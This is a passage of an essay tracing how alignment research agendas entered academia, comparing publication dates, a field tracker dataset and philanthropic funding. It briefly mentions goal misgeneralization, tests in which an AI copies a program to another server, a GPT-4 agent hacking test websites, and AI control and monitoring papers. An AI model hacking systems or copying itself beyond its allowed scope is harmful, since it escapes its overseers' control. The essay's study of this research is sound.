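Publication seems to have changed little. The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* first joked that one could count the academic decision theorists who adopt the theory on a single finger, meaning Levinstein. An added correction says that Levinstein doesn't adopt it either, which makes the number "literally zero". This is a critic's impression, not a survey. If the correction is right, Levinstein, the academic co-author, helped get the theory into a leading journal without holding it himself, so co-authorship is weaker evidence of endorsement than readers may assume.

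Philosophers can consider a theory legitimate without agreeing with it, and they do work on theories they reject. Schwarz, who refereed the rejected paper, and MacAskill both engaged with this theory in detail, but in informal online writing before the journal article appeared. Christiano has suggested that academics and the theory's supporters partly disagree about what decision theory is for. If so, more journal articles might not lead them to agree.

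Newcomblike problems reached machine learning more easily than the decision theory about them did. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) studies how learning agents behave when their environment responds to the policy they follow. It is about how existing algorithms behave, so readers can judge it without deciding which theory of rational choice is right.

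### Goal misgeneralization

Work on goal misgeneralization, such as the example of an agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level, reached a main conference much faster. The first preprint appeared in May 2021, and ICML published the work the following year, though it was not a joint paper in the strict sense.

The experiments were already ordinary machine learning in 2021, before Cambridge's David Krueger joined as last author and the name changed. Those changes fit the idea that an academic translated a forum concept for a wider audience, but any laboratory could already repeat the experiments, which used standard video games and a standard training method. Reviewers also didn't need to accept a theory of advanced AI to see that the agent ignored the coin.

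Independent uptake is harder to date. A DeepMind team led by Rohin Shah published its own examples in October 2022, but DeepMind is a company, and Shah had advised on the 2021 preprint. Krueger also co-wrote *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the 2025 study of ways to avoid the problem. These papers show that the concept lasted, but not that university researchers unconnected with its originators adopted it.

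### Interpretability and singular learning theory

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out step by step how a trained network produces its answers, began outside the nonprofits. Olah, one of the four people who advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's agent foundations research in 2016, led a series of articles on circuits that began in March 2020, when he was at OpenAI. Steinhardt, another of the advisers, was the senior author of Redwood's 2022 study of GPT-2 small. Both went on to work on the agenda that overtook agent foundations, which may reflect what they already thought good research looked like.

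University researchers were already studying which parts of a language model's internal activity produce its answers before Redwood's joint paper appeared as a preprint in November 2022. In February of that year, Kevin Meng of MIT and his co-authors at MIT, Northeastern and the Technion posted *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which NeurIPS accepted that year. They disrupted a model's processing of a sentence about a fact, then restored its internal activity one piece at a time to see which pieces brought back the right answer.

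Nonprofits may still have made the field larger, especially through MATS, where interpretability dominated the winter 2023–24 program. The agenda could also spread easily because GPT-2 small is free to download and runs on modest equipment, and a newcomer can produce a paper by applying an existing method to a new behavior.

Singular learning theory moved in the opposite direction, from universities to a nonprofit. In ordinary statistics, a model with $d$ adjustable numbers pays a penalty for complexity that grows as $\frac d2\log n$, where $n$ is the amount of data. Sumio Watanabe showed that the penalty can be smaller for models in which many settings of those numbers produce the same behavior, as in neural networks. If $L_n$ is the average error of the best setting, the overall score $F_n$, where lower is better, is roughly

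$$F_n\approx nL_n+\lambda\log n,\qquad \lambda\le\tfrac d2$$

The learning coefficient $\lambda$, of which Timaeus uses a local version, can be far below $d/2$.

Daniel Murfet and colleagues at Melbourne applied this theory to deep learning in a 2020 preprint, three years before Timaeus existed. The joint study of how transformers develop during training followed in early 2024. In 2025, ICLR accepted a paper from the collaboration on using a version of the coefficient to track how attention heads specialize. Timaeus turned the theory into an alignment program and hired people to pursue it, but didn't have to win academic respect for the mathematics. It is too early to tell whether researchers without ties to Timaeus or Melbourne will adopt the alignment program.

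### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Researchers test an AI system for dangerous capabilities by giving it a task that would be harmful in the real world, or a safe imitation of one, and measuring how far the system gets. The task might be to break into a practice website or copy a program to another server. METR began this work in 2022, when it was still part of ARC.

*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), an early joint paper, proposed that developers test for these risks before training and releasing powerful models. DeepMind led the paper, with co-authors from ARC, Cambridge, Toronto and Montreal. The first such paper accepted at a major conference was probably the *WMDP Benchmark*, at ICML in 2024. The Center for AI Safety created the benchmark with Berkeley and other universities to test whether models have knowledge that would help someone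 build weapons or attack computers. It uses multiple-choice questions, so it measures knowledge and not the ability to act on it.

University researchers with no apparent tie to METR had already begun such work by then. In February 2024, nine months after the joint paper and eleven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported that an agent built on GPT-4 could hack test websites without human help. The release of GPT-4 probably mattered more than the joint paper, because language models available before 2023 would mostly have failed such tests.

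### The dates compared

| Agenda | Early joint paper | Early main-venue acceptance | University work without a clear tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 2015, Oxford | Outside the main venues: UAI 2016 | Little; hard to separate from tied work |
| Functional decision theory | 2017 draft, with Levinstein | In philosophy: *Journal of Philosophy*, 2020 | Critics, from 2018 |
| Goal misgeneralization | None in the strict sense | ICML 2022 | No clear case |
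| Mechanistic interpretability | 2022, Berkeley | NeurIPS 2022 | By February 2022 |
| Singular learning theory | 2024, Melbourne | ICLR 2025 | Before Timaeus existed |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 2023, several universities | ICML 2024 | February 2024 |

Some of these dates may be too late, since an obscure workshop paper could predate any of the joint ones.

A public dataset from 2026 attempts a fuller history of the field, sorting 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as foundings, grants and publications, into 18 research directions. Foundations and strategy account for six of the nine events up to 2013 (67%) and 6% of those from 2024 on. This comparison needs caution because the early sample is so small. The compiler also warns that event counts reflect how much was collected rather than how much happened, and that more effort went into collecting events from recent years.

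Individual entries also need checking. The dataset correctly dates MIRI's turn to technical research to 2013, but it gives MIRI's founding year as 2005, when the organization changed its focus. MIRI was founded in 2000. The dataset also spreads CHAI's starting grant of $5.6 million over two years instead of five.

Interpretability reportedly received about 37 times as much scientific attention as would be expected from its grants, but much of that gap may come from how the grants were classified. The compiler counted only about $1 million in grants for interpretability and classified Open Philanthropy's $20 million for Redwood in 2021 and 2022 as AI control funding. Redwood also worked on interpretability in those years, so some of that money should count as interpretability funding. Counting a quarter of it that way would make the interpretability total about six times as large.

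The six histories leave out successes like training models from human feedback. In the dataset, preprints on this and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Alignment researchers helped develop the technique, and companies then made it a standard part of building chatbots. Few of the people who now publish on it would describe themselves as working on an alignment agenda. A study limited to subjects still known by their alignment names will miss the ones that universities adopted most completely.

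### What moved the agendas

One explanation is that university co-authors vouched for unfamiliar ideas and put them in terms that other academics could use. Such help was needed. Open Philanthropy believed in 2016 that how MIRI communicated had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid of being associated with it. Goal misgeneralization fits the explanation best. But agent foundations had co-authors at Oxford, Cambridge and the Australian National University by 2016, and most universities still ignored it. Levinstein got functional decision theory into a leading journal, but few if any philosophers adopted it. University researchers were already working on interpretability and singular learning theory when the joint papers appeared, so those papers can't have brought them in.

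Alternatively, an agenda's closeness to existing research may have brought it both co-authors and acceptance. This explanation accounts for more of the dates. Interpretability, goal misgeneralization and tests for dangerous capabilities all produce experiments on systems that machine learning researchers already use. The 2016 reviewers' complaints about agent foundations were largely about its distance from existing research. They said that the algorithms were too slow to run, the notation was unfamiliar, and nobody had compared the results with standard methods. The same reviewers admired the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar, which extended a tool that a community of researchers already used.

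However, an agenda's closeness to existing university research is easy to see in hindsight, and a good co-author can create some of it. Changing the term "objective robustness" to "goal misgeneralization" made the paper more familiar to its readers without changing the experiments. To avoid circular reasoning, someone would have to rate each agenda's early papers without knowing whether universities later took it up, perhaps by judging whether a doctoral student could have repeated the main result with public code and a standard benchmark. AI control would be an awkward case because its experiments use ordinary language models, yet it has only 9 papers in the tracker. The agenda was young, though, and some related work may be listed under monitoring, which has 53.

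Better models and more money could also have changed what nonprofits and universities studied at the same time. The tracker lists 48 safety papers for 2022 and 370 for 2024, and a few dozen joint papers could not have caused so large a rise. Capable language models gave both groups something new to study, and Illinois's work on hacking appeared within a year of GPT-4's release. Money alone had less effect, since about $14 million for MIRI did not bring agent foundations into university departments. Departments might have taken up more of that research if the foundation had paid professors directly.

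The dates therefore suggest that universities took up these agendas mainly because the agendas were close to existing research and models had improved. Co-authors seem to have affected how quickly an agenda was accepted, and in what wording, more than whether it was accepted. Six agendas are too few to settle the question, especially when the same people appear in several of them. The tracker's public data would allow a better test. For each subject, a researcher could count the papers each year with no link to a nonprofit or its funders, then check whether that number rose faster after the first joint paper than in similar subjects without one.

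### The influence of philanthropic money

Critics doubt that this growth reflects universities' free choice. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have formed a single community around AI safety. It sustains itself through forums, career advice, forecasting, research, prize competitions and large infusions of capital. Its members have moved into companies, universities and policy organizations, which keeps their ideas influential. On this view, a professor's work on an alignment agenda may reflect a funder's priorities, so it would be a mistake to count it as independent approval.

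The 2016 episode supports part of that criticism. One foundation chose the advisers, set the questions and decided how much weight to give the answers. A year later, it decided to spend several million dollars because of a single favorable review. Few academic fields depend so heavily on how one organization interprets the evidence.

Open Philanthropy funded more than its favorite agenda. It supported MIRI despite its advisers' doubts, partly because it wanted a greater variety of approaches and thought traditional funders were unlikely to support MIRI's. Open Philanthropy is also acknowledged in only about 5% of the tracker's safety papers, which suggests its reach was limited. That figure is a minimum, because a scholarship or a grant to a whole center can shape a student's choice of topic without being mentioned in the paper.

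Government agencies and companies also influence what researchers study, and a professor who accepts a grant for work she already wanted to do hasn't changed direction. To measure a funder's influence, it is useful to compare what researchers proposed before and after new money became available. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks. Comparing the earlier and later publications of winning applicants with those of applicants who narrowly missed out would show how much the money changed what they studied. Open Philanthropy has the list of unsuccessful applicants, so it would have to run the study or share the records.
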